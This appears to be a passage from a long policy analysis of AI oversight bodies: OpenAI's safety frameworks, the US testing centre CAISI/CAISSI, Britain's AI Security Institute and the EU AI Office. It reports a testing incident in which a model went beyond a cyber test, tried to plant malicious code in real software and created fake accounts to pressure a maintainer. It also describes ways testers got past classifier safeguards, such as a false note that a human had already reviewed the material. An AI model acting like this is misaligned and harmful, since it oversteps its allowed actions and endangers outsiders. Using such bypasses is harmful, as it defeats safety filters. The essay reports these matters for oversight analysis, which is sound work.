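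Under California's AI safety law, SB 53, OpenAI can face penalties for breaking the safety framework it publishes to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain compared this framework, published in May 2026, with OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. The voluntary framework makes OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has become dangerous and whether the safeguards are good enough. The SB 53 framework leaves out the group's role.

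This result complicates proposals to protect company units by making the companies' promises binding. Companies that write their own promises have a reason to promise less if they can be penalized for breaking them. Minimum standards written by the government would avoid that problem, but the accord is voluntary, so a company can agree to standards in September and neglect them once the White House loses interest.

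### Companies and governments as hosts

Company and government units both depend on a sponsor, who can leave or change priorities. Britain's data ethics centre lost its purpose as ministers changed, and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after the team's two leaders left. Microsoft's leaders stayed but changed their priorities in response to competition. A rival's product can change a company's plans within weeks, whereas government units are usually secure until the next reshuffle or election.

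Government and company units differ more in how they are closed. Congress had to pass a spending bill to close the Office of Technology Assessment, and the office's defenders could force a vote on keeping part of it. The dismissed members of the American privacy board could ask a judge to reinstate them. Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in a video call, and the team's employees could appeal only to the manager who had made the announcement.

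Government units also leave more public evidence than company teams, so it is much easier to tell whether they still have the means to do their work. The British centre's board published its minutes, and MPs could ask a minister where its staff had gone, though the answers were inconsistent. At OpenAI, a magazine revealed details of Superalignment's computing power, and testimony in a lawsuit over another matter revealed the delays that the company's committee had requested.

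OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company can legally protect an oversight body through contracts, charters and special shares. Such protection can go further than a statute in one respect, because *Trump v. Slaughter* limits how far Congress can protect agency heads from a president but does not prevent a company from fully protecting its trustees from its chief executive. The difficulty is getting a company to agree. Anthropic's founders volunteered, while OpenAI gave two states a say over its committee only when it needed them not to block its restructuring.

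## The US AI safety institute and its successors

The US government's AI testing centre has none of the legal protection that OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust have. It has had three names since 2023, and it had three people in charge between April and July 2026. It still tests AI models, but the administration has restricted what it can publish and has brought its senior staff closer to the White House.

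### From safety to innovation

President Biden's administration announced the AI Safety Institute in October 2023 as part of an executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. NIST had experts in testing and a reputation for impartiality, but it could not force a company to provide a model.

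The institute therefore needed companies to cooperate. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, according to EA Crux Project, a reference site. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In Lewis's data, agencies faced a higher risk of closure when the president came from a different party than the agency's founder. Because the institute had no statute behind it, the new administration could have closed it with an announcement. Instead, in June 2025, the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission.

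Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a break with the past. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators.

The work changed less than Lutnick's language suggests. Like the original institute, the centre would sign voluntary agreements with developers and test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also compare American models with those of foreign adversaries, check the adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave), and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

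This last task could conflict with the testing. If the centre announces that an American model is dangerous, foreign governments gain an argument for regulating it, so the centre's staff have a reason to be cautious about what they publish. But the centre's work on Chinese models may have helped it survive by giving an administration suspicious of safety rules a reason to keep it.

The centre also renegotiated its earlier testing agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new agreements cover research as well as testing before and after a model's release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a description of them from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI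 agency we need*, but the centre continued testing models.

### A director for four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic was part of the reason. Earlier that year, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

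Officials presumably knew where Burns had worked when they made the appointment, so a conflict of interest doesn't easily explain why they reversed it so quickly. It is still reasonable to object to someone from an AI company running the office that tests that company's models.

Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official described the appointment as temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with China, cites reports that the White House had forced Fall out but also calls the departure a resignation, so the letter is weak evidence of a second dismissal.

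NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting head since then. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which leaves him less time to argue for the centre inside the government. Freeman and Jacobs list leaving agencies without permanent leaders as a method of structural deregulation, although disorganisation could explain this vacancy just as well.

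### Left out of the decisions

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies an important part of the government's AI testing. It told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Republican senator Budd (2026) explained in a letter to the White House that these officials would also decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers.

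The order also called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days.

The classified work arguably belonged elsewhere, since the centre's 2025 mission put it in charge of unclassified evaluations and the NSA has far more experience with cyberattacks. But some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised.

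The centre also had little say in decisions about particular models. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the company's models went offline. The centre is part of that department and seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier, but Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The centre was also barely involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

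No rule required anyone to consider the centre's findings before making these decisions. If the department had needed a written assessment from the centre first, officials could still have overruled it, but they would have had to address its findings.

### The halt to public reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the new order into effect. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

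A report on exactly how a model helps an attacker could help other attackers, so the centre has good reason to withhold some details. This is a weaker reason to stop publishing altogether, because the centre could describe the risk without including the instructions.

The first objection from Congress came within weeks, on 26 June, when Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

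In August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the changes of director and the removal of the testing agreements from the website. Khanna was also concerned that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the centre to study such content and publish its evaluations where appropriate.

The centre has published some research since the halt became public, so the Associated Press's report in November that it had stopped was too broad. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the halt became public. In July the centre and its British counterpart reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had not stopped it from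 attempting to develop cyberattacks.

The centre has also published more general work. In October it joined the NSA (2026) and other agencies in issuing advice on preparing for AI incidents. On 24 November it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that AI gives a person, for example in making a weapon. NIST says the public can comment until 22 February 2027.

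The publications NIST has listed since June deal with Chinese models or general methods, and none reports a new test of an American company's model. Researchers and members of Congress therefore can't see what the centre found in American companies' models or whether the companies fixed any problems.

The White House has also kept the wider testing arrangements secret. It finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

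### A new name and new supervisors

The centre's latest name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mission statement is nearly identical to the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI". NASA is also updating its communications because of the order, according to a note on its web page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024).

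A change in who supervises the centre matters more. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. That would explain why Budd addressed the June letter to them and only sent Lutnick a copy.

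A White House official told The Information that the move followed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. A month later, the Associated Press described informal reporting to the White House, relying on two former officials.

The decisions on Mythos and Fable give some reason to hope that closer ties will bring the centre more prominence and money, because being inside NIST had not given it much influence. Its staff may be harder to ignore if they work alongside the people making the decisions.

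ABC News reported that critics worry the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, though the White House did edit the American privacy board's first report when that board was part of the president's office. Cairncross also helped order the halt to the centre's public reports and would now supervise some of the people who write them.

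The halt in publishing makes the new reporting line riskier. If the centre published its findings, companies and outside researchers could challenge any that looked wrong, and staff could point to the published version if an official later misrepresented it. While the findings stay private, someone could soften them without outsiders noticing. The critics therefore have the stronger case for now, though giving the centre the right to publish without White House approval would address much of their concern.

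### Ten million dollars

The centre received $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. It had also received $10 million in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American centre's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ because Transformer includes a $10 million loan to the centre from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan is spread over two years and brings the centre's funding for this year to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

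The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, and its work is easier to find in the safety documents that companies publish with their models. Transformer found that the documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none from the American centre. The centre may have reported problems to the companies privately. But finding ways around a model's safeguards takes skilled people a lot of time, and the centre has fewer such people.

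The centre also has trouble competing for technical staff. At a House hearing in July, Kratsios said that the experts it needs could easily earn more at private companies. Transformer described the centre's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and named Paul Christiano as the centre's head of AI safety. Two months later Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee.

### The bills in Congress

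In June the House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

Hardly anyone involved thinks the bill's $20 million a year is enough. Obernolte believes the centre needs closer to $100 million. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, favoured an increase, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the $100 million amendment. Kratsios told the July hearing that the centre could use more resources.

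Obernolte withdrew the amendment anyway, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for the centre was $20 million.

Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, according to Roll Call. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because if Congress later raised the budget to $100 million but kept the cap, the centre could buy more computing power without being able to hire enough people to design the tests.

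As of late July, the full House had not yet voted on the bill. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The centre would license independent organisations to audit AI models. Companies would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

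The draft would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats thought it went too far. By July their opposition had left it with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, so Obernolte and Trahan were trying to pass parts of it separately. Transformer suggested that lawmakers might return to the section on the centre after the November elections.

H.R. 9363 takes a slower approach, calling for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. The argument for leaving is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety testing. The Department of Energy already has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. But every department has its own priorities, and the centre would lose its connection to NIST, which people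 trust to measure things impartially.

The bill would strengthen some of the seven features much more than others.

| Feature | In late 2026 | If H.R. 9363 became law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A decision by the executive branch | An act of Congress |
| Budget line | Up to $10 million for 2026, plus a loan | Up to $20 million a year, if Congress votes the money |
| Leaders | The administration can replace them at will | Probably no change |
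| Function | Testing models and helping to develop voluntary standards | Much the same |
| Outside supporters | OpenAI and members of both parties | The same, plus the committee that wrote the law |
| Access | Voluntary agreements with companies | Still voluntary |
| Approval steps | None for releases, though the centre has agreed to help test AI for a federal procurement platform | A study of whether it needs more authority |

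A later administration could close the centre only if Congress repealed the law or stopped funding the centre. But the reported provisions would not have kept Burns in the job or prevented the halt to public reports. Congress could address the second problem by requiring the centre to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker.

### Why companies support the centre

In early June, about a week before news of the halt, OpenAI called for a stronger centre with more funding. Voluntary testing helps the company because the centre's experts can find a flaw before criminals do, and the company doesn't risk a fine by letting them look. Lutnick's 2025 statement also made the centre the "primary point of contact" for industry, and one office that understands the technology is easier to deal with than several agencies that each want their own tests.

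The export controls on Mythos and Fable gave companies another reason to want a centre with more authority. Companies can't prepare for an argument among the president's advisers the way they can for a technical test when they know what it measures. A stronger centre might make such decisions more predictable, even if it sometimes delayed a release.

OpenAI may also support the centre out of self-interest. A federal tester that cannot compel companies to do anything is more comfortable for them than a regulator, and Congress could cite it to justify overriding stricter state laws. The Great American AI Act would have combined such a tester with an override of state laws. OpenAI's support therefore doesn't show that the centre's tests are demanding, and a company might withdraw its support if the centre began blocking releases.

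Corporate support may have helped build agreement in Congress about the centre's budget, but it did not keep the public reports going. Companies can benefit from the testing without those reports, because the centre can give them its results directly. Researchers and legislators are probably more dependable supporters of publication.

### Whether the 2023 institute still exists

The institute still exists by Lewis's definition. Its name has changed twice, but it is still located within NIST and its main function is still testing models.

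The answer is less certain under Greasley and Hanretty's approach, which also counts replacements as endings. The centre renegotiated its agreements with companies after its first name change, which suggests it had to re-establish some relationships. But it continued the same testing programme, so "replacement" seems too strong.

The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, when Lutnick deliberately gave it a new purpose. The centre was renamed in autumn 2026 because the government had changed its vocabulary, but its mission hardly changed. Scholars who treat any new name as an ending count both events as endings, despite this difference.

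The list of transitions that Kuipers and colleagues prefer would include both name changes and any formal transfer of the centre to the White House. It would probably omit the informal reporting that began in 2026, since the centre still officially belongs to NIST, and it would not include the halt to reports on American models.

The institute has been partly weakened. It still has technical staff and access to models, and the loan has increased its funds, but it has no permanent director and can no longer freely tell the public what it finds.

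Under Lewis's definition, expanding the institute could end it more easily than these losses have. If Congress gave it $100 million, a new name, a home outside NIST and the job of licensing auditors, it might count as terminated.

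## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as the American centre, with several times the money and staff. It tests advanced models before release and advises the government on the risks. No law entitles it to see a model or requires developers to act on its results. Even so, the institute is now working under its third prime minister and has outlasted the department that housed it. Bloomberg has described the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

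### How it grew

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, with £100 million in initial funding. The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had brought in outside experts to secure Britain's Covid vaccines quickly. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had just published an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow down the race to build "God-like AI". He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

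The taskforce's reporting line probably mattered as much as its funding. The older ethics centre had depended on successive secretaries of state who cared less and less about it. Sunak had launched the taskforce himself and wanted it to succeed, so other departments had a reason to cooperate.

Hiring was harder, because AI companies pay far more than the civil service. The institute has since advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, about half of it an allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment, can also let departments skip the usual open competition for some posts. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though companies still pay more.

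In November 2023 Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute at the same time. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

The government intended the institute to be permanent, but legally it was just part of a department. After Labour won the election in July 2024, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a Financial Times conference in November that the government would legislate within a year to make the testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's length body. Two years later it has done neither. The ethics centre had waited nearly three years for its own statute before ministers gave up on the idea.

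In February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, with a new team working on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A month earlier, Kyle's department had split up what remained of the ethics centre, whose best-known review was about biased algorithms. The government no longer seemed to have a central unit whose main subject was algorithmic bias.

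The narrower mission may have helped the institute politically. Four months later the Trump administration also removed "Safety" from the American institute's name, and a British body that tested for cyberattack and weapons risks was easier to defend in Washington than one that also examined prejudice and speech. The British institute continued testing for dangerous capabilities under its new name.

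### Moving to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute from the start. The department's responsibilities went to several others. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. On 30 November the institute's blog still described it as part of the old department.

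A break-up like this is dangerous for a small unit because ministers can divide its staff among the successors, as they did with the ethics centre. The institute, however, moved intact and ended up closer to the prime minister.

The Cabinet Office, the institute's new host, also took over AI strategy and the job of getting civil servants to use AI. A new AI Taskforce, which has little in common with the 2023 body of the same name, will look for ways to use AI for growth and better public services. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model that the Cabinet Office was about to give to thousands of officials, the Cabinet Office would have a reason to play down the finding. There is no sign that this has happened.

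The institute has put its funding at £66 million a year, which fits the American comparisons. The money comes through its host's budget, so ministers could reduce it without a separate vote in Parliament. The institute has some protection because it is useful to several parts of the government. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who attends Cabinet, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that it was working alongside the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. He promised that the institute would supply evidence for new security rules.

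### How a test works

A test begins when a developer offers the institute a model, choosing which version to share and when. The developer may switch off some of the safeguards that ordinary users would face, because refusals can hide what the model could do for someone who got round them.

The institute's staff then set the model tasks. In a common cyber test called capture the flag, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. Staff repeat the test many times because the model may take a different route on each attempt. They can also measure the length of the longest task the model can complete reliably. Narayan told Parliament that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of the trend. A length that doubles every five months grows more than fivefold in a year, so a report on last year's models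 is a poor guide to what this year's can do.

Staff also test a model's safeguards by trying to trick it into giving dangerous help. If they succeed, they tell the developer how they did it.

The developer learns the results, and the law allows it to fix the problem, delay the model or release it unchanged. The institute uses what it finds to advise ministers and security officials. The public sees whatever the institute or the company decides to publish.

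Companies sometimes fix the flaws that government testers find. In September 2025 Anthropic described what British and American government testers had found in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. Adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material could get it past a filter, and Anthropic fixed this flaw. The testers also found a way to encode harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them, and the company redesigned part of its safeguards in response. Anthropic credited the British and American testers jointly, so it is hard to know how much of this work was British.

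Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That is better evidence of influence than most oversight units can offer, but it doesn't show how many the developers fixed. Fixing a filter also costs a company fairly little. A harder test would be a finding that gave a company reason to delay a profitable model for months, and there is no public example of the institute causing such a delay.

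### When the institute's own test went wrong

In July 2026 the institute discovered that models in its cyber tests had been acting against real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 attempts by the company's model Mythos 5 at a capture-the-flag challenge. In nine, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected outsiders. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was normal practice there at the time, and the cyber safeguards were off.

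In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people used. It created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer to accept the code. According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

The institute stopped the tests, investigated and published a report on 4 August. It has since restricted internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and strengthened the barriers around the models. In October it and Anthropic published separate analyses of why the model had behaved as it did.

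The institute deserves credit for reporting this, since no law required it to. The incident was still embarrassing, because the government's own AI testers had apparently not done enough of what the government was advising others to do. Narayan told Parliament that following the National Cyber Security Centre's existing advice, along with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, which also included escapes at AI companies.

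### Seventeen days without access

In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, despite the voluntary access agreement made at Bletchley Park. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee asked the next government to identify any company that had refused. In 2026 the institute again had trouble getting access, this time because of the US government.

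The US government had been restricting access to American models for months. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

By 9 September Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and working with the US government to extend access.

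On 22 September, the day Burnham met Trump at the United Nations, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two versions of GPT-6. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped to halt the American centre's public reports.

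A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to go first "because they're American companies" and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is reasonable if a model can find security flaws nobody has repaired yet, but it is less clear why it required excluding a close ally's testers. They might have found some of the same flaws, and there are few enough of them that a leak is fairly unlikely.

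The White House reversed the ban within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the institute could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Narayan. The White House's own reasons are unclear. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump's representatives and two companies did not immediately answer questions from Reuters.

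Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for at least 32 days by then. The length of the interruption matters less than what companies release during it. When the institute tests a model before release, the company can fix flaws before the public is exposed to them. After release, both the institute and criminals can find any flaws that remain.

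The institute had relied on companies' goodwill, and the episode showed that it also needed their government's. Anthropic had let the institute test its earlier models before release, and there is little reason to think it had changed its mind about the value of testing. The company was already in a long dispute with the administration, which had taken some of its models offline that summer, so it was in a poor position to refuse the request.

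A British law would have helped only partly. Parliament could require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. But if the US government then told the company not to share the model, the company could obey both governments by delaying its British launch, and the institute would still not have the model. The law would, however, give American companies a commercial reason to argue Britain's case to the White House, because they would lose sales during the delay.

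The institute also has some work that doesn't depend on anyone's permission. It can download and test open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, a gap that used to be six to ten months. Testing such models therefore gives the institute a delayed view of what the leading American models can do.

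### The ten gaps

Two days after the access story appeared to be over, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four AI developers, and finally the institute and senior officials. The committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party.

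The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" and lists ten gaps in the system around it. Five concern the period before a model's release. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, no independent check on companies' safety claims and too few controls on how companies train and use models internally. Companies don't have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.

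The other five mostly concern what happens after something goes wrong. Companies have no duty to report incidents, and the government has no power to restrict or halt a model. Safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models. People harmed by a model have inadequate ways to get compensation, and employees who raise concerns have too little protection.

Suppose the institute finds that a new model can usefully help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the developer's own staff conclude that the risk is small. Under the present arrangement, the developer can release the model the same day. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. If Parliament gave the institute a right to see every model, the institute would miss fewer tests, but developers could still ignore the results unless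 someone had the power to stop a release.

A power to halt releases would also have limits. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could keep a company from selling a model to British customers, but it could not make an American company stop offering it elsewhere. Even keeping an open-weight model from British users would be difficult, since anyone can copy the files. The power would be strongest against companies with many paying customers in Britain, which are also the most likely to cooperate already.

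The committee wants the government to combine several approaches, including targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. Companies now make most of the decisions about which risks society should accept, and the committee argues that a government that answers to Parliament should make them instead.

### Should a separate body regulate?

If Britain creates these powers, it will have to decide who holds them. In September, a different parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI law and a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). If that body held the powers, the institute could remain a research and testing body without the power to punish anyone.

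The main argument for keeping testing separate from enforcement is that companies share more with a body that can't fine them. The institute asks for unreleased models with safeguards switched off, and for enough detail about those safeguards to attack them properly. A company that expected penalties would probably route every request through its lawyers and hand over only what the law required. Britain already has a similar separation in aviation, where one body investigates accidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame, and another licenses airlines.

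The July incident adds a second argument. The institute runs some of the most dangerous AI tests in the country, and someone outside it should be able to inspect how it does so.

The counterargument is that the openness lasts only as long as companies, and now the White House, want it to. Relying on goodwill may also affect the institute's judgement, because it has to stay on good terms with companies whose products it criticises or they could stop sharing. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, a House of Lords committee asked in early 2024 for better governance and transparency at the institute to prevent regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it watches.

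Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid because the community of people involved is small. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained in September that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how ARIA could keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Clifford did not work for the institute, but its staff could easily face similar conflicts.

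A separate regulator would also be hard to staff, because few people in Britain can do this kind of testing and it would compete with the institute for them. If it hired none, it would have to rely on the institute's findings. Companies would soon realise that whatever they showed the institute could reach the regulator, and much of the benefit of separation would disappear.

Much therefore depends on when the institute may pass on what it learns. Under one workable rule, the institute would share ordinary findings only with the developer, and would tell the regulator about a serious danger if the developer refused to fix it. The regulator could also order a test if a company refused the institute access. Most cooperation would remain voluntary, but refusing would have consequences. This seems better than letting the institute fine companies or changing nothing, though it would do little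 against another request from the White House.

The institute might also be more secure if a regulator needed its tests to carry out legal duties. In Greasley and Hanretty's data, regulators were among the British bodies least likely to disappear, and a regulator that relied on the tests would object loudly if ministers tried to close the institute.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest an alternative that doesn't require a regulator. They want the institute to depend less on early access and do more for Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that check AI systems for paying customers. Several foreign institutes already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. The institute could help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. Government buyers would then have a list of approved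 checkers.

This would give the institute supporters with money at stake and a role in purchasing decisions, both of which it lacks. It would also take the institute beyond its current remit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching its technical staff, who would have less time to test the next dangerous model if they were also writing standards for accountants and consultancies.

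### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham about the risk of losing control of AI. The institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on its website the next day, and the prime minister's office published it too. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

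Burnham repeated the warning before a parliamentary committee that day, telling MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He called for an international agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Fischer-Nielsen (2026) wrote in a Danish newspaper report, *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, that Burnham's government had until then been more relaxed about AI than the rest of Europe.

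Few small government units can get a prime minister to repeat their warning within a day. The American centre would have needed White House permission to publish anything similar. But Burnham chose to listen and to publish, and the next prime minister need not do either. The letter also affected the government's discussions more than its actions.

Ministers have avoided committing to legislation on frontier AI. When Onwurah asked on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough, Narayan had not yet announced any plan to replace them. The statement to Parliament three days later listed a cyber security bill and £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI and biological risks and one on responding to AI incidents, but no law on frontier AI. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential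 interventions under consideration".

In October Narayan was preparing to tell AI companies that they could not be left to regulate themselves. However, the planned amendments to the cyber security bill would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, would have to report an attack, but the developer of the AI model used in it would still have no obligations to the institute.

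There is a decent case for the G20 agreement that Burnham wants in 2027. The biggest developers are abroad, and a company facing one set of rules across the G20 couldn't avoid them by staying out of the British market. But an agreement would need the United States, whose president has argued that AI companies should largely police themselves. Britain could pass a law on access to models without waiting for him, and the European Union has already given its AI Office the power to demand such access.

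## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has legal powers over AI companies that Britain's institute lacks. It has had them only since August 2026, so it is an early test of whether such powers make companies listen to an oversight unit and help the unit last.

### An office inside a department

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, set up the AI Office by its own decision before the EU's AI Act had passed. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect that February, and the Act came into force in August.

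The decision made the Office part of the Commission's digital policy department (DG CONNECT). It lacks the separate founding law, legal personality and budget that an independent EU agency would normally have. It works under the department's annual management plan, and its officials were to come from the department's existing staff. Its operating money comes from the AI section of the Digital Europe Programme, which runs until the end of 2027.

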